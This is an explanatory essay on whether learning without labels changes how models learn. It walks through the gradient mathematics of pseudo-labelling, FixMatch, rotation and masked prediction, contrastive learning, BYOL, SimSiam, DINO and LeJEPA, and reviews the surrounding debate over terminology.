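# Learning without labels: does self-supervised and semi-supervised learning change how a model learns?

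## Labels, targets and what would count as a different mechanism

Self-supervised and semi-supervised learning are ways of training models on data that mostly or wholly lack labels. A label is an answer that a person has attached to a training example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. The image classifiers that revived interest in neural networks in the 2010s learned from large collections of labelled photographs. Large language models get most of their early training from plain text, where nobody has marked any answers and the next word serves as the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this is a new way of learning, closer to how an infant comes to understand its surroundings, or the old procedure with answers from a new source.

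### How a model learns from an example

A model in this field is a program with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares them to knobs whose settings determine what output the program produces for each input. Changing the settings makes a different program, and training is the search for good settings. A neural network passes its input through many successive transformations. Its parameters are also called weights, and there may be billions of them.

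A training example reaches the model as numbers. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 120,000 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. The model uses these numbers to compute an output, such as a probability for each category on a list. The target is whatever the training procedure compares that output with, and the loss measures how far apart the two are. When the target is a quantity, such as a house price, the usual loss is the squared difference. For categories, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target category. If the target is "cat", a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6, and a model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1.

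Gradient descent is the standard way of bringing the loss down. For each weight, the procedure works out how the loss would change if that weight moved by a tiny amount, then moves it a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

and training repeats it many thousands of times over different examples. A low loss on the training examples is only a means. What people want is generalisation, good performance on inputs that played no part in training, and they measure it on a test set kept aside for the purpose.

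The formula is the same wherever the target came from. The target can be a person's judgement or a computer's calculation, as long as the output can be compared with it. Much of the disagreement over names starts from this fact.

### Four kinds of training

In supervised learning, a model trains on pairs of inputs and labels to predict the label of a new input. Semi-supervised learning has the same aim, but only a few of the examples are labelled, and it tries to make use of a much larger unlabelled set as well. One old method is self-training, in which a model trained on the labelled examples predicts labels for the rest. These predictions, called pseudo-labels, become targets for another round of training.

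Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for structure in the inputs. The k-means algorithm, for instance, sorts examples into k groups by their distance from k central points.

Self-supervised learning also starts from unlabelled data, but a program computes targets from the data themselves. It might hide words in a sentence and have the model predict them. Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), give the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". To fill the gaps well, a model has to learn that lions chase wildebeest in the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens.

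The formal definitions in Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, put the two procedures side by side. Supervised training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\phi(h_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an input and y its label. The network h is the encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers, its representation, and g is a final part that turns the representation into a prediction. Self-supervised training minimises

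$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(k_\gamma(h_\theta(x_i)),\, z_i\big)$$

where z is a target that a program has derived from the unlabelled data. The program might cut a short stretch out of a speech recording, so that the missing stretch becomes z and the remainder becomes x. Nobody needs to have that gap filled. It is a pretext task, set only to make the encoder learn useful features. When this first stage, pretraining, is over, engineers throw away the final part k, keep the encoder, and put it to work on the downstream task that they actually care about, usually with a small labelled set. They may adjust the whole network again, which is fine-tuning, or freeze the encoder and train only a simple linear classifier on its representation. As a test of what the representation contains, the second option goes by the name of linear probe.

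*A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2020) notes that the definitions of these kinds of learning overlap for some methods. It also notes that pretraining followed by fine-tuning is, as a whole, neither unsupervised nor self-supervised, because fine-tuning uses labels. The clearest difference between semi-supervised and self-supervised learning is when the task of interest is introduced. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labels for that task from the beginning, whereas a self-supervised encoder may finish pretraining before anyone has decided what to use it for.

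### Why researchers wanted to do without labels

The most obvious reason to learn without labels is that labelling can take a lot of time and effort. In *Other Forms of Learning*, a university course page, Rudzicz imagines a company with 250,000 old support tickets, of which people have labelled 1,200. At two minutes a ticket, labelling another 10,000 would take about 333 hours. Labelling the whole archive would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's working time. Other labels are harder to get because they require a specialist or, for the shape of a protein, a laboratory experiment.

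Adding labels also brings diminishing returns. According to Ericsson and colleagues, the performance of supervised systems had grown roughly with the logarithm of the number of labelled examples, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the labelled set by the same factor again. They cite results suggesting that self-supervised representations improve along a similar curve as unlabelled data accumulate. The attraction of self-supervision was therefore the lower cost of adding data that nobody has to annotate, rather than a better curve.

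Labels also have limited coverage, which money does not fully solve. Meta AI points out in its post that people cannot label everything in the world, and that some tasks, such as translation for languages with few written resources, have too little labelled data to train on. A label records only what somebody thought to ask, so the label "cat" leaves out that the cat is asleep on a sofa.

LeCun and Misra write that babies learn how the world works largely by observation, and so come to expect that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall. A small child who has seen a few drawings of cows can recognise almost any cow, but the supervised systems of the time needed many images and might still miss a cow lying on a beach. They attribute this difference to background knowledge, or common sense, which they call "the dark matter of artificial intelligence", and propose self-supervised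 learning as a promising way for machines to acquire it.

They offer this as a working hypothesis with two parts, and either could be wrong on its own. Critics have replied that children may depend on teaching more than the hypothesis allows. Even if infants do learn mostly by watching, a network that fills in hidden words or matches distorted photographs may not learn the same things they do. The post supports this second part with an analogy and with the success of pretrained language models, but that success is evidence that the method is useful, not that it resembles a child's learning.

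### The argument that the names are brands

Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, argues that "unsupervised", "semi-supervised" and "self-supervised" are mostly brand names that follow fashions in the field, and that the methods behind them are all variants of supervised learning.

Hernandez-Garcia's argument starts from a narrowing of the term "supervised learning", which in everyday use among deep-learning researchers had come to mean classifying examples that people had annotated. Jing and Tian (2019), in *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, define it by its human-annotated labels and count self-supervised learning as a subset of unsupervised learning. The textbook definition is wider. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, describe supervised algorithms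 as those that learn to associate inputs with outputs from examples of both. They say that a person often has to provide the outputs, but "the term still applies even when the training set targets were collected automatically". Hernandez-Garcia relies on that clause. If a program turns a photograph on its side and records "90 degrees" as the target, the turned photograph is an input and the angle is an output, so learning to predict the angle from the photograph is supervised learning in the textbook sense.

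The same chapter contains a piece of mathematics that helps the argument along. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A learner can model the sentence "the cat sat" by estimating how likely "the" is as the first word, how likely "cat" is after "the", and how likely "sat" is after "the cat". This turns an apparently unsupervised problem, describing how the data are distributed, into a series of supervised ones. Language models are trained on the problem in this form. A supervised problem can also be turned into an unsupervised one, because a learner that has modelled inputs and labels together can calculate the probability of a label given an input.

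As evidence for fashion, Hernandez-Garcia cites LeCun's change of terms. In December 2016 LeCun gave a keynote called "Predictive Learning", about what many people meant by unsupervised learning. In February 2019 he presented similar ideas as "Self-Supervised Learning", and explained on social media that "unsupervised" was a loaded and confusing term. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) traces the same change through LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which supervised learning is the icing and the bulk of the cake was unsupervised learning in 2016 and self-supervised learning from 2019. The survey also finds that most papers from before 2020 describe such work as unsupervised and most later ones as self-supervised. This history shows that the name alone is poor evidence of a new kind of learning, but not that the methods stayed the same, since new techniques also arrived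 in those years. *Self-supervised Learning* (2020) traces an older, narrower use of "self-supervised" to robotics, where one sensor's signal supplied the target for another's.

Hernandez-Garcia also argues, less convincingly, that purely unsupervised learning is an illusion, because every successful learner relies on prior knowledge and prior knowledge is a form of supervision. The no free lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen cases when averaged over every possible distribution of data. Any learner that succeeds in practice must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. But if every built-in preference counts as supervision, so does the design of the network, and "all learning is supervised" becomes true by definition and has no bearing on whether removing the labels changes anything.

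In a Meta AI post, LeCun and Misra call "unsupervised" an ill-defined and misleading term, because self-supervised learning uses far more feedback signals than ordinary supervised learning does. A labelled photograph typically provides one target, while a page of text with a hundred hidden words provides a hundred. Hernandez-Garcia remarks that these methods could have been called "hyper-supervised", but asks that nobody adopt the word.

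### Why the origin of the target may still matter

Even if all of this is true of the training loop, it may still matter who or what supplied the target. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) says that supervised and self-supervised learning both provide supervision, one from human labels and the other from automatically generated data. Goodfellow and colleagues, whose textbook Hernandez-Garcia relies on, write that supervised and unsupervised learning are not formally defined terms, because no objective test distinguishes a feature of the input from a target provided by a supervisor. But they add that "unsupervised" informally covers methods that need no human labour to annotate examples, which leaves room for a distinction based on where the target came from.

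The origin of a target matters because it affects what information the target can add. When a program hides a word or rotates a photograph, it computes the target from the unlabelled data, perhaps with a random draw. The target therefore contains nothing about the world that wasn't already in the data or the program. A person who writes "malignant" beside a scan may be drawing on years of training, or on a biopsy that the scan does not show. That label adds outside information, though how much a learner gains from it is an empirical question.

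Odaibo (2019), in *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?*, agrees that all machine learning is supervised to some degree, but proposes replacing the old division with one between internal supervision, by the data, and external supervision, by labels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, is internally supervised because its target is the image itself. Odaibo argues that it can learn features of images but cannot label an image as a dog until somebody has connected those features to the word. Odaibo therefore conjectures that no algorithm can learn beyond the scope of its supervision. This is hard to dispute as a point about names, but it does not settle whether the encoder has already separated dogs from cats before it is given either word.

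The distinction between supervision from inside the data and supervision from outside it is also unclear in practice. Odaibo counts k-means as internally supervised, while *A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* gives it as an example of an unsupervised method without self-supervision. A hospital record of whether a patient survived the next 30 days, one of the targets in *Introduction*, is not an annotator's opinion, but nobody could compute it from the patient's earlier measurements. Text is the hardest case to classify, because people wrote all of it and the unlabelled data already contains words such as "dog" that could serve as labels. The question is still disputed. *Position* (2026) argues that people supervise models trained without labels through the data and the learning objectives, and acknowledges that colleagues who discussed the paper sometimes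 flatly contradicted one another.

### Four questions inside one

Part of the trouble is that "does the mechanism change?" runs together several questions:

1. Does training update the weights in the same way?
2. Who or what supplies the target?
3. What assumption connects the target to the task of interest?
4. Does the trained model know or do different things?

Hernandez-Garcia's argument is mainly about how the weights are updated. An update rule other than gradient descent on a loss would clearly be a different mechanism. A target that changes during training is a less clear case. The label "cat" stays fixed, but some methods take their targets from a network that is itself changing, and it is reasonable to ask whether "the same procedure with other targets" still describes those methods.

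The target can come from a person, a program, an earlier version of the model, or an instrument's recording of an event. It is usually easy to tell which source a method uses, and the source matters because each can introduce different errors. A tired annotator mislabels an occasional scan, whereas a model that trains on its own predictions may repeat one mistake across thousands of examples.

When a model is trained on labels for the task of interest, the target is the answer that people want. Where those labels are missing, training relies on an assumption about how the target relates to the task. Training an encoder to tell which way up a photograph is assumes that the features useful for this are also useful for recognising what is in the photograph. Spreading a few labels over many unlabelled photographs assumes that similar photographs tend to share a label. This may fail if the photographs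 are similar in their lighting and the labels are people's names.

Experiments can show whether supervised and self-supervised models differ after training, but a difference does not by itself mean that they learned by different mechanisms. Two networks trained on the same photographs by the same supervised procedure, one with labels for dog breeds and the other with labels for the weather, will learn different things by the same mechanism. The gap between a supervised and a self-supervised model therefore has to be compared with the gap that a change of labels alone would produce. Conversely, two quite different training procedures might produce much the same representation.

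## How the methods make their own targets

A few lines of mathematics fully describe each of these training procedures, so the algorithms themselves provide evidence about whether learning works differently without labels. The target enters at the network's output, so any difference in how the weights change would have to start there.

A classifier computes a score $s_k$ for every category k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

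$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The target takes the same form, a list t of probabilities. If a person has labelled a photograph with the second of three categories, t is (0, 1, 0). The cross-entropy, $L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, extends the usual negative-logarithm loss to any such list. As long as the procedure treats the target as a constant, the gradient on the scores is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - t_k$$

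and the gradients for all the weights further back follow from these few numbers. The source of t appears nowhere in the formula. Squared error works in much the same way, since its gradient is twice the difference between output and target.

The methods differ in what the network receives and in how the target comes about:

| Method | Input | Target | Loss | Origin of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
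| Supervised classification | A photograph | Its category | Cross-entropy | A person |
| FixMatch (unlabelled part) | A heavily distorted photograph | The network's confident top category for a mildly distorted version | Cross-entropy | The network itself |
| Rotation prediction | A turned photograph | The angle | Cross-entropy | The program that turned it |
| Masked prediction | Text or an image with parts hidden | The hidden parts | Cross-entropy for text, squared error for pixels | The original data |
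| Next-token prediction | The text so far | The following piece of text | Cross-entropy | The original text |
| Contrastive learning | A distorted photograph and a batch of candidates | The candidate made from the same photograph | Cross-entropy over the candidates | The program that made the pairs |
| BYOL | A distorted photograph | An averaged copy's representation of another version | Squared error | The averaged copy |
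| DINO | A crop of a photograph | An averaged copy's probabilities for another crop | Cross-entropy | The averaged copy |

### When a model supplies its own answer

Suppose a network gives an unlabelled photograph of a fox the probabilities 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog". If a person labels it "fox", the target is (0, 1, 0) and the gradient on the scores is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the score for "cat" falls and the score for "fox" rises.

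When no person provides a label, the network's top guess can serve as the target. Then t is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The update raises the score for "cat" and lowers the other two, so the network becomes more confident in its existing answer, which is wrong here. If the target is instead the network's full list of probabilities, t equals p, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

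Using the top guess as the target is the simplest form of pseudo-labelling. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* applied it to deep networks and describes it as in effect equivalent to entropy regularisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio had proposed earlier in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is high when a prediction spreads over many categories and low when it concentrates on one. Entropy regularisation adds the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples to the loss, which pushes the network towards confident answers. In the fox example, the two methods give similar but not identical gradients, about (−0.31, 0.16, 0.15) for entropy regularisation and (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the pseudo-label.

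Neither corrects the network about the fox. Any benefit comes from using the same weights for every photograph. Pushing predictions towards certainty across a large unlabelled set tends to move the boundary between two categories into regions with few examples. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) calls the assumption behind this "low density separation", meaning that examples sit in dense regions separated by sparse ones. If cats and foxes form two separate clumps, the network can learn which clump is which from a few labels, and the unlabelled photographs help to place the boundary. If the clumps correspond to indoor and outdoor photographs instead, the same updates make the network confident in wrong predictions.

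Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, add a source of correction by separating the input that produces the target from the input that the network trains on. For each unlabelled photograph, their procedure

1. makes a mildly distorted version, for instance by flipping the picture left to right or shifting it by up to an eighth of its width;
2. runs the network on that version and notes the most probable category;
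3. discards the photograph for now if that category's probability is below 0.95;
4. makes a heavily distorted version, with random changes of colour or shape and a patch blanked out;
5. trains the network to give the noted category for the heavily distorted version.

In symbols, with $q_b$ for the prediction on the mild version of photograph $u_b$, $\hat{q}_b$ for the pseudo-label, $\mathcal{A}$ for the heavy distortion and H for the cross-entropy, the loss on n unlabelled photographs is

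$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b) \ge 0.95\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The procedure adds this to an ordinary supervised loss on the labelled photographs.

The fox photograph would contribute nothing here, because 0.7 is below the threshold. A photograph that passes would contribute very little under plain pseudo-labelling, because a top probability of 0.96 gives a gradient of only −0.04 on that category's score. With heavy distortion, the same photograph might get probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which makes the gradient (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1), more than ten times as large on the top category. Sohn and colleagues call the use of two versions crucial. In their 2020 tests with 250 labelled images in ten categories, their method had an error rate of about 5%, against about 50% for plain pseudo-labelling. By choosing the distortions, the programmer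 adds the knowledge that recolouring an animal or covering part of it does not change its species. The method still has no protection against a confident mistake. If the mild version of a fox photograph gets 0.96 for "cat", the update trains the model towards "cat" as strongly as a label would.

The threshold also changes which examples the network learns from as training proceeds. Few predictions reach 0.95 early on, so the labelled examples dominate, and unlabelled ones join as confidence grows. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this acts as a curriculum without anyone having to design one. Ordinary supervised training has no equivalent, since all the labels are available from the first step.

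Other semi-supervised methods use different means to make the target differ from the prediction. Temporal ensembling takes the target from an earlier stage of the same network, and Mean Teacher takes it from a second network whose weights are a running average of the first one's. In every case, a self-made target can correct a prediction only because something makes the two differ, such as a distortion, a second view or an averaged copy of the network. Hiding part of the input is a simpler way to create this difference.

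### Targets from a program or from the data

Rotation prediction is the self-supervised method that most resembles a supervised one. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turn each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train a network to say which turn it has received. With $F^y$ for the probability on turn y and $g(X|y)$ for photograph X after that turn, the loss for one photograph is

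$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{y=1}^{4} \log F^{y}\big(g(X|y)\big)$$

Predicting how an image was rotated is four-way classification with cross-entropy, and Gidaris and colleagues point out that it takes the same computation as supervised learning. The targets are fixed and free of error because each one is the rotation the program applied.

"Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations" argues that a network cannot tell how far a picture has been turned without locating the main object, recognising its type and knowing which way up such things usually appear. The network can learn the usual orientation only because people tend to hold cameras upright. A photograph of a ball gives no clue to its rotation, and satellite images would presumably give few. The method uses quarter turns because a computer can make them by swapping rows and columns of pixels, whereas changing a picture's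 size leaves faint traces that a network could detect and use without learning anything about objects.

The target is only a means to useful features, but the network still becomes specialised in predicting it. In 2018, Gidaris and colleagues trained a four-block network to predict rotations, then used labels to train a small object classifier on the output of each block. Accuracy was 89% with the second block's output and 62% with the fourth's. They assume this is because the later blocks had become specific to rotation. An engineer who uses such an encoder therefore has to choose which block's output to use, a choice that hardly arises when the network was trained on the task of interest.

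*BERT* (2018), which introduced an influential language model of the same name, uses masked prediction on text. It hides 15% of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each masked position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the cross-entropy with the original token. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), about one in ten of the chosen positions gets a random token instead of the mask symbol, which keeps the network from relying too much on that symbol. The symbol never appears in later use, so without such measures pretraining and fine-tuning would differ more than necessary.

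He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, do the same with photographs. They divide each picture into patches, hide about 75% of them, pass the rest through the encoder, and train a small second network to reconstruct the missing pixels. They hide a much larger share than is usual in text because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network could fill small gaps by extending nearby colours and edges. That isn't enough when three quarters of the picture is missing.

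Next-token prediction hides everything to the right. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the textbook's product of conditional probabilities,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and the categories for each term are the tokens of the vocabulary. If the text runs "The kettle boiled, so she made the", and the next token is "tea", then t is 1 for "tea" and 0 for everything else, and the gradient is p − t as before. Someone else might have written "coffee", and over many similar sentences the targets will disagree. If "tea" follows 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, the gradients cancel on average when the network gives exactly those probabilities. Supervised classifiers behave identically when annotators disagree about a photograph.

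These three methods therefore leave the weight update unchanged. The network is not given the hidden token or angle when it predicts, so the gradient does not vanish as it does when a network's own output is its target. If the network were given the token, it could copy it, and training would teach it little else.

### Contrastive learning ties a batch together

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, explain why one might not want to predict the data themselves. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a choice among 1,024 categories amounts to ten. A network that has to reproduce every pixel may spend most of its capacity on detail. They therefore set a multiple-choice question. Given some context c, such as the last stretch of a speech recording, the network has to pick the true continuation $x^{+}$ from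 a set X that also contains continuations taken from elsewhere, the negatives. Their loss, InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^{+}, c)}{\sum_{x_j \in X} f(x_j, c)}\right]$$

where f is a positive score for how well a candidate fits the context. As van den Oord and colleagues note, this is the cross-entropy of classifying the right candidate correctly. At its best, f comes to measure how much likelier a candidate is in this context than in general.

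*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduces SimCLR, a method developed for photographs. SimCLR distorts each of N photographs in two random ways, giving a batch of 2N versions. For each version, the right answer is the other version of the same photograph, and the remaining 2(N − 1) versions serve as wrong answers, or negatives. The score for a pair of versions is $f = \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)$, where sim is the cosine of the angle between their representations and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates near candidates from far ones.

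Suppose τ is 0.1 and a version has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.7 and 0.2 to two negatives. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The target is (1, 0, 0), so the gradient on the scaled similarities is about (−0.27, 0.27, 0.002). The update pulls the version towards its partner and pushes it away from the similar negative, while the dissimilar negative has little effect. If the similar negative is another photograph of the same breed of dog, the update pushes apart two images that would share a label.

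The formula still has the form p − t, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a similar loss from a supervised starting point. But contrastive learning resembles supervised learning less closely than rotation prediction does. An ordinary classifier's categories exist before training, and its loss for one photograph does not depend on the others in the batch. In contrastive learning, the other photographs serve as the categories, so the categories change with every batch and a photograph on its own has no loss. The same network also produces the representations of those other photographs, and the gradient flows into them too, so one update changes both a photograph's representation and the ones it is compared with.

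The number of negatives is also part of the task. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives each version 16,382 negatives, and Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that large batches helped. They also had to stop the network from finding the partner without learning about its content. Two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours, so the network can match them by colour alone unless the program distorts the colours. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch, caused a similar problem. When each processor computed these averages separately, the network could use traces of them to match partners on the same processor, so Chen and colleagues had to compute the averages across all processors.

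### Moving targets and the constant solution

Contrastive learning needs negatives because the encoder could otherwise make two versions of a photograph match perfectly by giving the same output for every input. This failure is called collapse, and it makes the representation useless. Self-distillation has no negatives, and researchers took some time to understand why it does not always collapse.

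The method began with an experiment reported in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020). Grill, Strub and colleagues froze a network with random weights, and a linear probe on its representation classified 1.4% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 categories. They then trained a second network to predict the frozen network's outputs, and a probe on the second network reached 18.8%. The second network's representation was better even though its targets came from an untrained network, so repeating the step, with each improved network providing targets for the next, might bring further gains.

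BYOL, short for the paper's title, does this continuously. It has an online network with weights θ, which training adjusts, and a target network with weights ξ. Each step makes two distorted versions of a photograph and sends one to each network. A small extra network on the online side, the predictor, tries to match the other side's output. With both outputs scaled to length 1, the loss is their squared distance:

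$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \bar{q}_\theta - \bar{z}_\xi \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(q_\theta, z_\xi)$$

The gradient changes only the online network's weights, θ. A stop-gradient blocks it from changing the target network's weights, ξ, which instead move slowly toward θ through the update $\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$, with m starting at 0.996 and rising to 1.

A constant output would bring this loss to zero, but Grill and colleagues did not see this happen. They hypothesise that BYOL's joint changes to θ and ξ are not gradient descent on any single loss. The online network moves to lower the distance, while the target network moves towards the online one whether or not that lowers the distance, so the pair need not settle where the loss is smallest. They also argue that the constant solution should be unstable. If the predictor is as good as possible, the remaining error is the part of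 the target that the online representation cannot explain. Discarding information from that representation can never reduce this error, so lowering the error does not push the representation towards a constant.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested which parts are necessary by removing them. Their method, SimSiam, has no averaged copy and passes both versions of a photograph through the same encoder. A linear probe still reached 67.7% on ImageNet, so the averaged copy is useful but not essential. Removing only the stop-gradient made the loss fall quickly to its lowest possible value, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, which is chance. Removing only the predictor also gave 0.1%.

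The experiment also shows that a lower loss can mean a worse network. A supervised network can reach a low training loss by memorising its training photographs and still do badly on new ones, but it cannot do so by giving every photograph the same output, because the labels differ. Labels also help prevent a constant output in Mean Teacher, which trains a network on a few labels alongside an averaged copy of itself. When Grill and colleagues removed the classification loss from a similar set-up, it collapsed.

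Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between two problems: choosing a target representation for each image with the weights fixed, and adjusting the weights with those targets fixed. On this account, every half-step is ordinary regression towards given targets. Alternating may make it hard for the model to collapse to the same output for every image, but it does not rule that out. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) objects that this account does not fully explain why SimSiam avoids collapse, a limit Chen and He had acknowledged.

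DINO is a self-distillation method that returns to the cross-entropy loss. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) give different crops of a photograph to a student network and a teacher network, which is an averaged copy of the student. Each network produces probabilities over a long list of categories with no names or fixed meanings, and the student trains to match the teacher. The teacher receives only the large crops, so the student has to predict from a detail what the teacher computes from most of the scene. If the student gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a close-up of fur and the teacher gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for the whole animal, the gradient is (0.3, −0.3, 0). A target from a second view can therefore overturn the student's first answer, which a target made from the network's own top guess cannot do.

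*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes two forms of collapse here. Either one category dominates for every photograph, or all categories get equal probability. DINO counters the first by centring, which subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, and the second by sharpening, which makes the teacher's probabilities more extreme. It needs both because each alone encourages the form of collapse that the other counters. In experiments in *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024), DINO collapsed without centring.

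The method of updating the teacher also matters. Caron and colleagues found that training failed when they copied the student's weights into the teacher at every step, but worked when they froze the teacher for a whole pass through the data. When the teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, the teacher outperformed the student throughout training. The targets were therefore better than the student's predictions, although the only outside knowledge came from the design of the crops.

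Self-distillation is standard supervised learning within a single step, but not over the whole of training. The targets depend on the history of the network that is learning from them, and training as a whole cannot safely minimise the loss that each step reduces.

### A constraint in place of the moving target

It would be natural to conclude that moving targets are what makes self-supervised learning a different mechanism. LeJEPA, from November 2025, is strong evidence against that. It belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict the representation of one version of an input from that of another. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare earlier efforts to prevent collapse in this family to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They do without the stop-gradient, the averaged teacher and the predictor, and keep one fixed loss:

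$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the representations of different versions of the same photograph. Minimizing this term alone would lead to collapse. The second term pushes the distribution of representations across a whole batch toward an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud that is densest in the middle and equally wide in every direction.

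Comparing distributions in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg compares them one direction at a time. It draws random directions, about a thousand in the recommended setting, and projects every representation onto each one, which gives one number per photograph for each direction. It then measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from the standard bell curve, and averages this distance over the directions to get the penalty. The Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the full distributions match. If the encoder gave every photograph the same output, each projection would be a single spike, and the penalty would be large.

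The choice of a round cloud comes from a proof about linear probes. If the total spread is fixed and nobody knows the downstream task in advance, a cloud that is wider in some directions than in others makes the probe less accurate for some possible task. The round cloud therefore has the smallest worst-case error. Balestriero and LeCun report 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe, and that ranking models by training loss closely matched ranking them by accuracy. With SimSiam, by contrast, the useless network had the lowest loss.

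In LeJEPA the gradient flows through both versions, and training descends a fixed loss. The stop-gradient and the slow copy were thus engineering solutions to collapse, which ordinary gradient descent can prevent in another way. LeJEPA still differs from supervised training in the second term of its loss, which compares a batch with a shape and has no target for any single photograph. Balestriero and LeCun observe that in supervised learning the labels both draw similar examples together and prevent collapse. Without labels, a method needs something else to prevent collapse.

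How well SIGReg does that job is in dispute. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 representations in 64 dimensions, confined them to a 32-dimensional slice, and adjusted them to score well on SIGReg's test. The test accepted 90% of these half-collapsed batches as round. Using more directions did not help, though larger batches did. They also found that the representations of trained LeJEPA encoders are not round, and argue that the two terms of the loss conflict. When a photograph is ambiguous between two kinds of thing, the representations of its versions point in different directions, and making them shorter can lower the first term. That would tie length to direction, whereas the two are independent in a round Gaussian cloud.

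Das and Chaudhari then tested stricter and looser constraints on 100 of ImageNet's categories. SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A constraint that enforced the round Gaussian more thoroughly reached 80.0%, and one that fixed the distributions of length and angle but let the two depend on each other reached 81.0%. Their final version of the looser constraint, PolarReg, beat LeJEPA and its variants on the full ImageNet by 1.8 points. The proof about worst-case tasks may well be correct and still be a poor guide, because the tasks people care about are not the worst possible ones. Every variant constrained the spread in some way, and the dispute is only about its shape.

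### Matching a distribution

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, derive many of these objectives from a single one. Let z and z′ be the representations of two related inputs, such as two versions of a photograph or two moments in a video. The researcher assumes a model P of how such pairs should be distributed, for instance that z′ lies close to z. Training then maximises

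$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(z, z')\big] + H[z, z']$$

where H is the entropy of the representations, here a measure of how widely they spread. The first term rewards pairs that fit the model, and the second penalises crowding. Together they are largest when the actual distribution of pairs equals the assumed one. A collapsed encoder does well on the first term and as badly as possible on the second.

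The methods differ in their choice of P and in how they estimate the entropy. SimCLR corresponds to representations on a sphere, with partners close together and the entropy estimated from distances to the other examples in the batch. In *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), the contrastive loss also becomes a comparison of two distributions as the number of negatives grows without limit. Mikulasch and Zenke show that blocking the gradient, as BYOL, SimSiam and some JEPAs do, approximately maximises the entropy of each representation given the others. This may still be consistent with the hypothesis that BYOL doesn't follow the gradient of any single loss, since an update can roughly follow an objective without being its exact gradient. The approximation made learning less accurate on simulated videos of a dot with complicated motion, where a stop-gradient model recovered the true positions only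 approximately, while one with a more direct estimate of the entropy recovered them well.

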